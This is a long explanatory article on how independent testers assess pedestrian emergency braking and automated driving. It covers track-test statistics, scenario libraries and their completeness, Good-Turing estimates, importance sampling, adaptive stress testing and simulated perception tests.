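The Camry had the best record in AAA's tests, with no impacts in 20 runs. If the car has a probability *p* of hitting the dummy in any one run, the chance of 20 clean runs is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which equals 0.05 when *p* = 0.139. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the Camry hits the dummy in less than about 14% of runs. The rule of three gives nearly the same answer, 3/20 or 15%.

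| If the car's true failure rate were | The chance of 20 clean runs would be |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 82% |
| 1 in 20 | 36% |
| 1 in 10 | 12% |
| 1 in 7 | 5% |

A car that hits one in 20 pedestrians on average would still have more than a one-in-three chance of matching the Camry's perfect record. AAA would need 299 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 100.

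Even the 14% limit applies only to an equal mixture of AAA's four conditions. For high-visibility clothing at night, the Camry made just five runs, and five clean runs can't rule out a failure rate of 45%. The runs were also nearly identical, with the same dummy walking at the same speed across the same dry track, so they provide very little evidence of how the car would respond to a child running between parked cars in the rain.

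A tester who measures distances learns more than one who only counts impacts. The Camry began braking 12.0 to 14.5 metres from the dummy in every run and never came closer than 1.3 metres. This consistency makes a failure rate near 14% seem unlikely in these conditions. The Tesla also avoided the dummy in all five night runs with high-visibility clothing, but it came within 0.5 to 0.8 metres, so a slightly worn tyre or damp road might have caused a collision.

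Testers can also pool results from many cars to learn about AEB as a whole. *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin* analysed 5,894 usable IIHS runs from 212 vehicles. The sample is large for studying AEB in general, but it averages only 28 runs per vehicle, spread over different conditions.

### The value of a reproducible failure

Testers need far fewer runs to show that a car often fails than to show that it rarely does. The Accord hit the dummy in high-visibility clothing at night five times out of five. By the same arithmetic, this shows with 95% confidence that it fails more than 55% of the time in that situation. Five successes would have shown, with the same confidence, only that it fails less than 45% of the time, which is still far too often for a pedestrian's safety.

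A reproducible failure is also useful to the manufacturer. Honda's engineers could put the same clothing on the same type of dummy, examine the car's internal data, change the software and repeat the test. They would not need to wait for a crash or estimate how many miles the car drives between encounters with road workers. The test doesn't measure how many people the fault endangers, which depends on how often cars encounter people in such clothing, but road workers and emergency crews routinely wear reflective clothing at night.

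### Dummies and tests known in advance

AAA's dummy was an adult man 71 inches tall with moving limbs, standing on a low robotic platform and walking in a straight line. A real pedestrian may hesitate, turn back or push a pram. The test could understate a system's performance if its network was trained only on people and fails to recognise a dummy, or overstate it if engineers have adjusted the network for dummies and it does worse with people. IIHS's crash data provide some reassurance, because they show no benefit from AEB on dark roads, which agrees with the poor results of the early night tests.

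When outside testers publish a test, manufacturers learn what to work on. This pressure probably produced much of the progress since AAA's 2019 test and IIHS's first night ratings, and the progress is real if cars now stop for more people. But it may be limited to conditions like those tested. The dummy in IIHS's standard test, for example, wears a black shirt and blue trousers. The old night ratings were informative, since the Forester earned the highest grade and stopped in almost every condition. But they missed a serious weakness in the CR-V, which earned the second-highest grade, "advanced", yet never slowed for a dummy wearing reflective strips.

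IIHS's *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards* reports that the redesigned 2026 Mazda CX-5 has a "good" pedestrian rating. This is encouraging, but a test with a dummy in dark clothing can't show whether Mazda has fixed the failure involving reflective strips.

A held-out test, whose content the developer doesn't see beforehand, would make it harder to tune a car narrowly to the test. For example, IIHS could publish a range of clothing, speeds and lighting, choose combinations at random on the day, and use the same ones for every car in that round. It would have to keep changing the combinations, because a connected car may send recordings of the test back to its manufacturer. Testers should therefore assume that a scene is secret only the first time they use it.

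This approach suits ratings better than legal standards. American law requires federal safety standards to be objective, and a manufacturer can't certify that its car passes a test it doesn't know. A standard can still cover a wide range of speeds and lighting conditions, and NHTSA can choose among them when it checks a car.

### The cars outsiders can't buy

Track tests need a car that the tester controls. AAA could get a Camry, fit it with instruments and drive it at a dummy 20 times. But nobody can buy a Waymo robotaxi, and a passenger can't direct one to a test track. Staging a hazard for it on a public street would endanger other people, and the company could end the test by withdrawing the car.

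The most automated cars have had the least independent testing. Buyers can look up how a Honda brakes for a pedestrian dummy at night, but people in Phoenix can't look up the same result for the driverless cars on their streets. Waymo has published accounts of its own track tests, and federal officials plan competency tests for automated driving systems, but neither gives outside testers a car to test.

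The results for automatic emergency braking (AEB) don't carry over to robotaxis. A robotaxi has more sensors and much more computing power, and it plans its whole approach to a pedestrian instead of intervening at the last moment. It may have no trouble with pedestrians wearing reflective strips. A tester could check this in one night with a dummy and reflective tape, but would need a robotaxi company to lend a car.

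## What is a scenario library, and how complete can it be?

A scenario describes a stretch of traffic, including the road, the actors, their movements and the conditions, precisely enough for someone else to recreate it in a test. A scenario library is a searchable collection of scenarios in a common format. Outsiders can't take a Waymo robotaxi to a test track, but they can write a scenario for a dangerous situation that Waymo, a rival or a regulator could test.

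### One child, three levels of detail

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) proposed describing scenarios at three levels. A functional scenario uses ordinary language, such as "a child steps out from behind a parked van into the path of the car". People can discuss it but can't run it on a computer. A logical scenario turns the description into parameters, each with a range. A concrete scenario takes one value from each range, so a simulator or a track crew can run it.

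| Parameter | Logical scenario | One concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Car's speed on approach | 15 to 35 mph | 25 mph |
| Car's distance from the child's path when the child comes into view | 5 to 40 m | 15 m |
| Child's speed | 1 to 3 m/s | 2 m/s |
| Gap between the van and the car's path | 0.5 to 2 m | 1 m |
| Child's height | 1.0 to 1.4 m | 1.2 m |
| Light on the road | 1 to 10,000 lux | 20 lux |

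In the concrete run, the car would hit the child after about 1.3 seconds if it did nothing. It needs 9 m to stop when braking at 7 m/s², so it has about half a second to detect the child and start braking.

Other values from the same ranges produce very different tests. If the child appears 5 m ahead of a car at 35 mph, no car could stop in time. At 15 mph and 40 m, the child will have crossed before the car arrives. A scenario therefore needs a pass mark before it can serve as a test. De Gelder, Op den Camp and colleagues (2024) draw this distinction between scenarios and tests in *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*.

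ASAM's *Scenario abstraction*, part of a standard from an industry body, adds an abstract level between the functional and logical levels. An abstract scenario consists of rules that a computer can read. In the van example, one rule might be that the car and the child would collide if neither changed speed, which excludes uneventful runs. Software can then search any map for suitable streets and generate concrete runs there.

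### A common format and common labels

Several companies can share a library only if their tools read the same file format. ASAM's OpenSCENARIO format, which is free to download, comes in two versions. The XML version, which ASAM (2026) last updated in May, suits precise runs. It sets out a scenario as a storyboard, in which a condition triggers an event and the event starts an action. In the van example, the condition is that the car comes within 15 m of the child's path, and the action is that the child walks forward at 2 m/s. A separate file describes the road.

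The other version, OpenSCENARIO DSL, is a programming language that can also express abstract scenarios. ASAM (2026) updated it in March and recommends it for large-scale testing.

ASAM acknowledges that simulators may produce different results from the same scenario file. A user can also specify every speed and distance but leave the software to work out each actor's exact path.

Libraries label scenarios by operational design domain so that users can find the relevant ones. ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), provides a common vocabulary for these domains. In April 2025, ASAM (2025) released OpenODD, a machine-readable format for describing them. With the labels "residential street", "parked vehicles" and "dusk", the van scenario would appear in a search for scenarios relevant to a city robotaxi, but not in one for a motorway truck.

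A search based on the intended domain can miss conditions that the car meets anyway. For instance, a developer may exclude floodwater from the domain, but a storm can still flood the road ahead. De Gelder and colleagues therefore recommend also using recorded drives to describe where the car actually operates.

### The main libraries

| | Safety Pool | StreetWise | SYNERGIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | University of Warwick | TNO, a Dutch research organisation | An EU-funded project |
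| Source of scenarios | Contributions from many organisations | Recorded driving on public roads | Other libraries, searched together |
| Size | Over 250,000 scenarios in 2022 | Dozens of categories recognised automatically in 2024 | Depends on the libraries it connects |
| Access | Credits, earned by contributing | Clients, through a web interface | Online platform |
| Main use | Testing and benchmarking | Generating tests and estimating risk | Finding scenarios for a given domain |

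Innovation News Network's *World's largest scenario database for automated vehicles opens to public* reported that over 450 organisations had enrolled in Safety Pool. The University of Warwick's *Test Scenario* still calls Safety Pool the world's largest public database of its kind, but gives no newer enrolment figure.

The number of scenarios in a library is a poor measure of the variety of dangers it covers. The van scenario alone produces a million concrete runs if each of its six parameters can take ten values, which is four times Safety Pool's total.

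The self-driving truck company Torc Robotics uses StreetWise to help show that its trucks are safe, according to TNO's *StreetWise*. Clients can export scenarios in the OpenSCENARIO format.

The EU's SUNRISE project, which ended in August 2025, produced a framework for safety testing instead of a library. CORDIS, the EU's research information service, describes one part of it as an online system for searching outside databases. The SYNERGIES project is developing that system further. Connected Automated Driving's *SYNERGIES Platform Goes Live* (2026) announced the launch of the project's platform in July, with a second release to follow within months. The project plans to include Safety Pool, StreetWise, the French library ADScene and material from the German project VV Methods.

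Germany's PEGASUS project helped establish scenario-based testing. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes its method as a response to the impracticality of proving safety by distance driven. *scenario.center* (Schuldes, Glasmacher and Eckstein, 2024) describes a newer German database that extracts scenarios automatically from recorded traffic.

Japan's counterpart is SAKURA, which Autonomous Vehicle International lists among the most popular scenario databases. In 2021, European and Japanese researchers published a white paper on aligning SAKURA's methods with those of HEADSTART, a European forerunner of SUNRISE. The international standard ISO 34502 sets out a framework for using scenarios to assess safety.

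### Measuring completeness

No library can contain every scenario, because a small change to any speed or position creates a new one. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, call the number "virtually infinite". A library can at best contain every kind of scenario that matters, with enough variations of each.

The simplest measure divides each parameter into bins and counts how many bins the tests have reached. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports 100% coverage of seven bins for speed, eight for angle of approach and nine for distance, using more than 1,000 scenarios. But nine well-chosen scenarios could achieve the same three scores, since each scenario fills one bin for each parameter. The scores don't show how many of the 504 possible combinations of speed, angle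 and distance bins the tests covered. They also don't measure coverage of glare or clothing.

Another method sets each range to include 99% of the values observed in real traffic, leaving out the most extreme 1%. If a library did this separately for six independent parameters, about 6% of real encounters would fall outside at least one range. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) warns that the parameters are often not independent, because road users react to one another.

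Researchers can also calculate how much data they need to find every category. A category that makes up one in 10,000 scenarios has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a collection of about 30,000. But this calculation requires knowing how common the missing category is. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) points out that a method based on predefined labels can't detect an unknown kind of scenario, because it has no label.

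*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, found that participating practitioners knew of no established way to decide when scenario coverage is sufficient.

### The Good-Turing estimate

A statistical method can estimate how much is missing from a scenario library without a list of the missing kinds of scenario. According to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022), I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed it while working to break the German Enigma cipher.

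Suppose a fleet records *n* hazardous encounters and analysts sort them into kinds. Let *p* be the probability that the next encounter is of a particular kind. The chance that this kind has not appeared in *n* encounters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The expected chance that the next encounter is of an unseen kind is therefore the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ over all kinds.

Nobody knows the values of *p*, but the kinds that have appeared exactly once provide a way round this. The chance that a given kind appears exactly once is *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, because it could turn up in any of the *n* encounters. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected number seen once. Dividing by *n* leaves the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost identical to the sum above when *n* is large. This gives the Good-Turing estimate:

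chance that the next encounter is of an unseen kind ≈ number of kinds seen once ÷ number of encounters

Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, explains the same result without the sums. If we remove one encounter from the record, its kind will be missing from the rest only if it appeared exactly once. When we repeat this for each of the *n* encounters, the share that would have been new is the number of kinds seen once divided by *n*.

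If a fleet records 10,000 hazardous encounters and 120 kinds appear exactly once, the estimated chance that the next encounter will be of an unrecorded kind is 120/10,000, or 1.2%. A fleet with 500 hazardous encounters a week should expect about six to be of kinds it has not recorded before.

The estimate can also distinguish between Koopman's two imaginary cars, which each met 1,000 surprises in a billion test miles. With 100 equally common kinds of surprise, almost none would appear exactly once, so the estimate would be close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 would appear exactly once, so the estimate would be 99%.

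One example of a kind may not be enough for a useful test. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to kinds that have appeared too rarely, as defined by a threshold the user sets. If 60 kinds appear exactly twice in the fleet's record, the chance that the next encounter belongs to a kind seen only once is about 2 × 60/10,000, or another 1.2%.

### Where the estimate goes wrong

The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a kind. If analysts sort the 10,000 encounters into 20 broad kinds, such as "pedestrian crossing", each will probably appear many times, and the estimate will be zero. If they also distinguish coat colour, sun angle and model of van, almost every encounter will be unique and the estimate will approach 100%. The useful level of detail separates situations the car handles differently, but nobody has a full list of the differences that affect a neural network's behaviour.

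The method also assumes that encounters are independent draws from traffic that doesn't change. If seven cars from one fleet meet the same unusual roadworks in an evening, that kind of encounter is recorded seven times, although it should count as one discovery. Such clusters make the estimate too low. If the fleet moves to a new city, the traffic changes and the old estimate no longer applies.

Most shared libraries are not random samples of traffic. Safety Pool scores each contribution partly on how distinctive it is, according to Autonomous Vehicle International, which should attract unusual scenarios. This is a sensible way to build a varied collection, but the share of scenarios that appear only once would reflect contributors' choices more than actual traffic. Combining libraries doesn't remove this bias, and de Gelder and colleagues warn that simply merging data from different sources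 gives inaccurate statistics.

The most serious problem for perception is that the record contains only what a person or system noticed. If a car drives past a chain without detecting it or touching it, the encounter may never be counted. Even a correct estimate of how often new kinds of encounter occur doesn't measure how much harm they do, so a missing 1.2% could include most of the fatal cases.

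A high Good-Turing estimate shows that the collection is far from complete at the chosen level of detail. A value near zero is reassuring only if the sample is representative and the kinds of scenario are defined narrowly enough.

### Movement and appearance

A library can cover every common movement and still be a poor test of perception. StreetWise, for example, works from lists of objects that the recording car has already detected, each with a type, position, speed and heading. A child behind a van becomes a moving point labelled "pedestrian". If the recording car missed the child, the scenario would not include the child.

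TNO uses object lists instead of raw sensor data because sensor makers keep their raw data formats and processing to themselves, and because object lists take up about a hundredth of the space. TNO also says StreetWise focuses on a car's control and decision logic, so it is not designed to test whether a camera can detect a child in a grey coat.

An object list provides enough information to work out some of the conditions that affect perception. The positions and sizes of the van and the child show when the van hides the child. The time, place and direction of travel give the angle of the sun, and StreetWise can add weather records to help show whether glare was likely. But the list doesn't contain the colour of the coat or how strongly its fabric reflects headlights.

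The Honda in the IIHS tests slowed for a dummy in black clothing under the brightest lighting but not for one wearing reflective strips. These two tests would be the same scenario in a library that recorded only movement and lighting.

ASAM's OpenSCENARIO format covers the appearance of road users and environmental conditions. The bigger obstacle is that somebody has to measure and enter those details, and a simulator has to turn them into realistic sensor data, which is itself a difficult problem. An alternative is to store the original sensor log with each scenario. This preserves the coat and the glare, but only as one car's sensors recorded them, so a company whose cameras are mounted elsewhere or whose lidar works differently can't simply feed the log to its own system.

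### Open or held-out scenarios

An open library lets small companies and universities run the same tests as large developers, and anyone can check whether a scenario is realistic. But developers can tune their software to published scenarios, just as they can to published track tests. If the library's operators keep scenarios secret, outsiders have to trust whoever chose them.

As with track tests, one compromise is to publish the ranges and keep the concrete values secret. For the van, developers would know all six ranges, but not which 200 of the million combinations a tester would draw. If the car failed in 1% of the combinations, 200 random draws would have an 87% chance of including at least one failure. If it failed in 0.1%, the chance would be only 18%, so the tester should also concentrate on the difficult parts of the ranges. Publishing the values after each round would let others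 check the test and developers fix the failures.

It is unclear who would hold the secret values. SYNERGIES's *CCAM Co-Creation Workshop* (2026), an invitation to an event in Brussels on 9 September, still listed as an open question who should own, share and govern scenarios.

### Who contributes

The companies with the most driving data have the least need to share it. Deepen AI's *Safety Pool Announces 100,000 Self-Driving Test Scenarios Ready For Download* reports that most leading developers, including Waymo, treated their scenario collections as proprietary. It was written by an investor in Deepen AI, which helped create Safety Pool, but the claim is plausible because a large collection is expensive to build and helps a company improve its cars.

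According to de Gelder and colleagues, companies can share scenarios without revealing secrets, because extracting a scenario removes confidential information about the recording car and the people around it. This argument is strongest for ordinary traffic. A scenario in which a company's own car failed is more sensitive, because it can reveal a weakness even without the sensor data. Removing the sensor data also takes out much of what another developer would need to test its own car's perception.

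Credits may encourage companies to contribute, but Safety Pool scores scenarios on their individuality and validity, so a company can earn access to the library without submitting its own failures. A library could give extra credit for scenarios based on real incidents and accept material from outsiders, such as the Austin school district's bus-camera videos.

### Turning an incident into a shared test

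ASAM gives three steps for generalising from a concrete case, such as a road collision. An analyst studies the case, works out which combination of circumstances made it special, and writes that combination as an abstract scenario. Software can then generate many variations of it.

The test can lose its value at the second step. An analyst who had only the paths of the car and the woman in the Tempe crash might write "pedestrian crosses at walking pace". Uber's software might have passed that test, because it might not have kept changing its label for a pedestrian without a bicycle. A useful scenario would keep the bicycle and vary its size, the bags on it, the lighting and the direction of crossing.

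If the cause of a failure isn't public, as with Waymo's collisions with gates and chains, an analyst can't be confident which circumstances were important. The test then has to vary everything that could plausibly matter, including the chain's thickness, colour and height, the background and the light. This takes more runs, but it avoids building one unproven explanation into the test.

A new test can be ready long before anyone knows how often the situation occurs. TNO rates the maturity of its scenario categories on a five-level scale. A category with a video and a written description is at level two. At level three, software can find more examples in driving data, and at level four there are enough examples to produce initial statistics on how common the situation is. Collecting those examples could take years for a rare event, such as a chain across a car park entrance, but a developer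 can test its cars against the first example immediately.

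## Can simulation find failures that road miles do not?

Once someone has written a scenario with a chain across a car park entrance, a developer can simulate it thousands of times overnight without putting anyone at risk. But if the simulator only copies ordinary traffic, a failure that happens once in 10 million miles on the road will also take about 10 million simulated miles, on average, to appear. Simulation's main advantage comes from using software to search for failures.

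### Making rare events common

Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van once in every 10,000 times a car passes one, and the car hits the child in 2% of those cases. The crash rate is then two per million passes. Measuring that rate to within 20% takes about 100 crashes, so a simulator that copied these frequencies would have to run about 50 million passes.

A tester can instead make the child run out in half of all passes. In 10,000 passes, the child appears 5,000 times and the car hits the child 100 times. Because the child runs out 5,000 times as often as in reality, the tester counts each crash as 1/5,000 of a crash. The 100 crashes then add up to 0.02, and 0.02 ÷ 10,000 gives two crashes per million passes. This is the correct rate, and the tester needs only 1/5,000 as many passes to find it.

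Statisticians call this importance sampling. Let *P*(*x*) be the real probability of a traffic situation *x*, *q*(*x*) its probability in the simulator, and *C*(*x*) the chance that the car crashes in it. The real crash rate is the sum of *P*(*x*)*C*(*x*) over all situations. Multiplying and dividing by *q*(*x*) changes nothing:

Σ *P*(*x*) *C*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *C*(*x*)

The right-hand side is the average result when the simulator draws situations with its own probabilities and weights each crash by *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). It gives the correct rate on average for any choice of *q*, as long as the simulator has some chance of drawing every situation where the car can crash.

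An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in a single test. Suppose the car also crashes once in every million passes without a child, because it brakes for a phantom object and a truck hits it from behind. The true rate is then about three per million. Only 5,000 of the simulated passes have no child, so the test has a 0.5% chance of including one of these crashes and will nearly always produce an estimate of two per million. If it does include one, that crash counts as about two, and the estimate jumps to over 200 per million. Importance sampling saves time only on dangers that the tester, or the tester's software, has made common in the simulation.

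### Searching for the likeliest crash

Adaptive stress testing uses software to search for failures. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee (2018) applied the method to a prototype system for preventing mid-air collisions. It requires only a simulator that reports whether a failure has happened and how likely each step towards it was, so testers don't need to know how the system works internally.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) adapted the method to a car approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph. At each moment, the search software chose how each pedestrian accelerated and how wrong the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed were. It received a large penalty if a run ended without a collision, and this penalty grew with the pedestrian's distance from the car. Each unlikely choice added a small penalty. Using reinforcement learning,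 which is trial and error guided by a score, the software searched for collisions and then for the most probable ones.

The car in this experiment had deliberately simple driving software that ignored pedestrians until they were in the road. The search found collisions that resulted from this rule, although nobody had programmed it to look for the weakness. It also controlled the measurement errors, so it could combine an awkward pedestrian movement with a bad reading. But these errors only shifted a pedestrian's measured position or speed. The search could not make a pedestrian disappear or change label, as happened in Tempe, unless an engineer added those errors to its options.

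Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, point out that the search used in adaptive stress testing tends to find crashes that no car could avoid, and to keep finding the same kind. They added knowledge about driving to the search and found a wider range of failures, but the results then depend again, in part, on what the tester thinks of.

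Lee also describes a version that looks for situations where one system fails and another does not. A developer could use it to compare a new software release with the previous one. Such a search might have exposed the school-bus defect in Waymo's August 2025 release, provided the simulator included school buses.

### From 190 million tests to 91,000

Adaptive stress testing produces examples of crashes, but doesn't measure how often the car crashes. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) describes a way to do both using reinforcement learning. The vehicles around the tested car behave like ordinary human drivers most of the time. At selected moments, a neural network makes one of them do something dangerous, such as cutting in, with a learned probability. Importance sampling then corrects the crash rate to account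 for these maneuvers being more frequent in the test than in ordinary driving.

To get around the curse of rarity when training that network, Feng and colleagues removed the uneventful moments, which made up more than 99% of the training data, and joined the rest together. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility, gives a driver running a red light as an example of a moment they kept.

On a simulated two-lane highway, an accelerated testing method took an average of 91,000 tests of 400 metres each to measure the crash rate to within 30%. Ordinary simulated traffic required 190 million tests, about 2,100 times as many. The method therefore reduced the simulated distance from 76 million kilometres to 36,000. For 25-kilometre trips, it was about 940 times faster than ordinary simulated traffic.

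Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two test tracks among virtual vehicles. They reached the same precision in 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, while ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million runs on each. The paper bases its claim of a speed-up of up to 100,000 times on these results. But the car's sensors couldn't detect the virtual vehicles, and the method varied only the traffic and the roads, not the weather. The saving therefore applies to finding dangerous traffic, and there is no reason to expect the same saving for perception failures.

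The same research group has since turned the method into a proposed independent test, described in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried it on Autoware.Universe, free Level 4 driving software. They first ran 14 basic driving tasks at several levels of difficulty, and the software passed six. It had no collisions with pedestrians at a crosswalk, but collided in 79% of the tests in which a pedestrian crossed elsewhere. They then put the software in simulated traffic and estimated that it would crash about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate.

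Autoware.Universe is probably much worse than the software in a commercial robotaxi, so the crash rate is weak evidence about Waymo. The more useful result is that outsiders found faults its developers didn't know about. For example, the software stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, and the developers fixed this after Liu and colleagues reported it.

### Feeding errors to a working car

Testers can also use a simulator to learn which perception failures matter most, by feeding false information about the street to the software that controls the car. Nascimento and colleagues did this in an experiment first released in 2025 and revised in 2026. They took the positions of other vehicles from the simulator, added ordinary measurement error, and then corrupted the result before passing it to the control software. In each run, the car had to find a gap and cross a one-way street. Five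 vehicles with right of way approached from the left at up to 34 mph.

There were 18,356 runs. In the 8,695 without injected errors, the car crashed about 1% of the time. The other 9,661 covered six types of error:

| Injected error | Odds of a crash, compared with no injected error |
|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.2 times |
| Blind region 40 to 60 degrees wide | 4.9 times |
| Positions rotated by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.5 times |
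| Phantom vehicle | 2.2 times |
| Information delayed by 0.29 or 0.58 seconds | 1.8 times |
| Distances wrong by up to 100% | 1.5 times, not statistically significant |

Errors that removed a vehicle were the most dangerous, but the risk also depended on an error's size, its direction and which vehicle it affected. A delay of 0.29 seconds made no significant difference, while one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds of a crash. Rotating the positions 25 degrees to the right made a crash seven times as likely, but rotating them to the left had no significant effect, probably because of where the traffic came from. When the missed or phantom vehicle was third in the queue, crashes were rarer than with no injected error. The order in the table could therefore change at another junction. Nascimento and colleagues tested only this one, and they used simplified control software.

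They also varied how often the errors occurred. At a probability of 1% or 5%, errors made no significant difference to the odds of a crash, but at 50% they raised the odds to 8.5 times the normal level. Intermittent errors raised the odds to 2.3 times normal, and errors that lasted for a whole run raised them to 3.9 times. The 3.9 figure probably understates the danger of lasting errors, because the software determined only once, at the start of each run, whether the error would occur. The five probabilities averaged 18%, so about four in five of these runs should have had no injected error.

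The same arithmetic makes another of the paper's results doubtful. Lasting errors reportedly reduced the average closest distance to another vehicle, which was 8.62 metres without errors, by 1.73 metres. But if only 18% of the runs contained an error, the average could have fallen by at most about 1.57 metres, even if the distance in all of those runs had been zero. Either the two sets of runs differed in some other way or errors occurred more often than the paper describes. Comparisons between types of error are therefore more trustworthy than comparisons with the error-free runs.

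### Fog, low sun and a hidden stop sign

Injecting errors into a simulation can't show when a real perception system would make them. To show that, the simulator has to produce images and feed them to the system's neural network. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, by staff of the US standards institute NIST, tested five camera networks this way using the free driving simulator CARLA.

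The simulated car approached a stop sign at 30 mph and needed 25.55 metres to stop. The networks passed if their average confidence that there was a stop sign reached 0.75 before the car came within that distance of the sign and did not fall below 0.75 afterwards. The first set of tests combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four levels of obstruction, for a total of 972 scenes. A second set added 1,056 scenes with harsher weather and more kinds of obstruction.

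The networks struggled in fog and low sun, but they also failed in some scenes with clear weather. When a parked ambulance hid part of the sign, their confidence was almost zero at 25.55 metres and reached 0.75 only at 13.55 metres. The ambulance partly explains this result, since a human driver would also have seen less of the sign. A sign with altered colours and texture tested the networks better because nothing blocked the view. In bright daylight, their average confidence fell from about 0.65 to 0.15 as the car came closer, then rose and fell several times before it settled.

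The NIST team also drove a real car towards a stop sign with a person standing in front of it. At 10 mph, confidence dropped from about 0.85 to 0.15 when the sign was 10 metres away, and recovered by 7 metres. At 25 mph, none of the networks detected the stop sign when the car was 19 metres away, the distance it needed to stop. A developer who treats agreement between networks as evidence of reliability would have been misled.

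The paper presents these drives as confirmation that its simulated results reflect the real world. The drives confirm that hidden signs cause late and unstable detection on real images, but neither tested fog or low sun, so they can't show that simulated fog affects a network the way real fog does. CARLA's images are not photorealistic, its weather is simplified, and its cameras don't blur at speed.

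### The gap between the simulator and the road

Simulators that give the driving software a list of nearby objects don't test perception. SUMO, the traffic simulator used in Feng and colleagues' experiments, represents a vehicle by its position and movement, so a car that can't detect pedestrians wearing reflective strips could pass every test in it. Other simulators generate sensor data, which does test perception, but the results are only as reliable as the data's match to what real sensors would record. If the software draws reflective strips as plain grey bands, the car may detect pedestrians wearing them in simulation but miss them on the road.

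Developers can avoid this problem by replaying recordings of real drives, but a recording soon stops matching the test. If the new software brakes earlier than the old software did, the car's cameras should be further back, while the recording still shows the street from the old position. The simulator then has to create a new view.

Graphics software can draw that view from a model of the street. A generative AI network trained on recorded drives can also produce the sensor data. Developers are looking for ways to use such data in training, and the NIST paper suggests that generative AI could produce more realistic weather and motion blur. The paper also warns that synthetic training data can make a network perform worse on real roads. For testing, the main worry is that a generative network learns from the same recordings as the car. If those recordings contain few chains or ropes, the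 chains and ropes it generates may look plausible to an engineer but be wrong in details that affect detection.

The simplest way to measure the gap between simulation and reality is to compare overall statistics. Liu and colleagues' simulated human traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles, and real traffic in Michigan had 3.00. This is good evidence that the simulated drivers crash about as often as real ones, but the comparison doesn't test the simulated images.

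To check a simulator's images, a tester can record real scenes, rebuild them in the simulator and run the same perception software on both. The tester needs to compare the results scene by scene, because the overall miss rates can match even when the software fails in different scenes. Suppose the software misses a pedestrian in 20 of 1,000 real scenes and in 20 of the 1,000 simulated copies. If only four of those misses occur in the same scenes, the simulation has failed to reproduce 16 real failures and produced 16 that didn't occur in the real scenes. An engineer who fixed all 20 simulated failures would fix only four of the 20 real ones.

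A tester can also train a second network to tell real images from simulated ones. If that network does no better than guessing, it can't detect a difference between them. That is encouraging for common scenes, but the score is an average, and a few badly simulated reflective jackets would hardly change it.

The most demanding check of a simulator is whether it can predict the results of a physical test before engineers run it. For example, a simulator running Honda's software should reproduce the car's failure to slow for a pedestrian dummy wearing reflective strips in the IIHS tests. If it does, and also predicts the results for clothing that wasn't used to build the simulator, engineers have good reason to trust it for similar scenes.

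### Running a company's software in an outside laboratory

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, write that no systematic programme of outside testing yet exists for self-driving cars. Their proposed tests treat the car as a black box, so testers observe what it does without seeing how the software works. They also assume that the car's functions are free of errors and ask whether it makes safe decisions. A laboratory looking for perception failures would have to drop that assumption and supply sensor data:

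| What the laboratory needs | Reason |
|---|---|
| The exact software release that is on the road | A special test version could behave differently |
| The car's computer, or an equivalent | A slower or faster computer would change delays |
| The position and data format of every sensor | The simulator must produce data the software can use |
| The stored map, or a way to make one for the test streets | Most robotaxis rely on a map |
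| Matching recordings from a real car and the simulator | The laboratory must measure the gap |
| The system's list of detected objects, as well as the car's path | The path alone can't separate a perception failure from a planning failure |
| Scenarios that the company hasn't seen | The company could otherwise tune its software to them |

For a purely end-to-end system, which may have no list of objects, the laboratory could compare runs with and without the pedestrian.

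A laboratory doesn't need source code to run a test, so a company could allow independent testing while keeping its code secret. *LLMSec-AV* (2026), a study of security weaknesses in driving software, notes that outsiders can't inspect the source code of companies such as Waymo, Zoox and Tesla, and that reviewers get documents and statistics instead. For a laboratory test, the company could deliver a sealed computer containing a compiled, encrypted program, and the laboratory would see only its inputs and outputs. This protects the software fairly well. Sensor formats and object lists would still reveal something about the design, but a contract could limit who sees them.

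The scenarios need protection too, because a company that hosts the tests on its own computers can record them and train on them. The laboratory should keep the sealed computer offline and erase its logs before returning it, or assume that the company has learned every scenario in the test. A company may also fear that publishing a failure would show pranksters how to stop its cars or cause a crash. The laboratory could give the company a set period to correct the fault before publishing the details, as security researchers often do with software flaws.

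Cost is a more serious objection, though connecting the simulator to each company's sensors and checking the results against real recordings would probably cost more than computing time. The 91,000 tests in Feng and colleagues' highway experiment, at about 20 seconds each, amount to roughly 500 hours of driving. Even if producing realistic sensor data made the simulation ten times slower than real time, 100 computers could finish in about two days. Varying clothing, lighting and weather as well would take longer.

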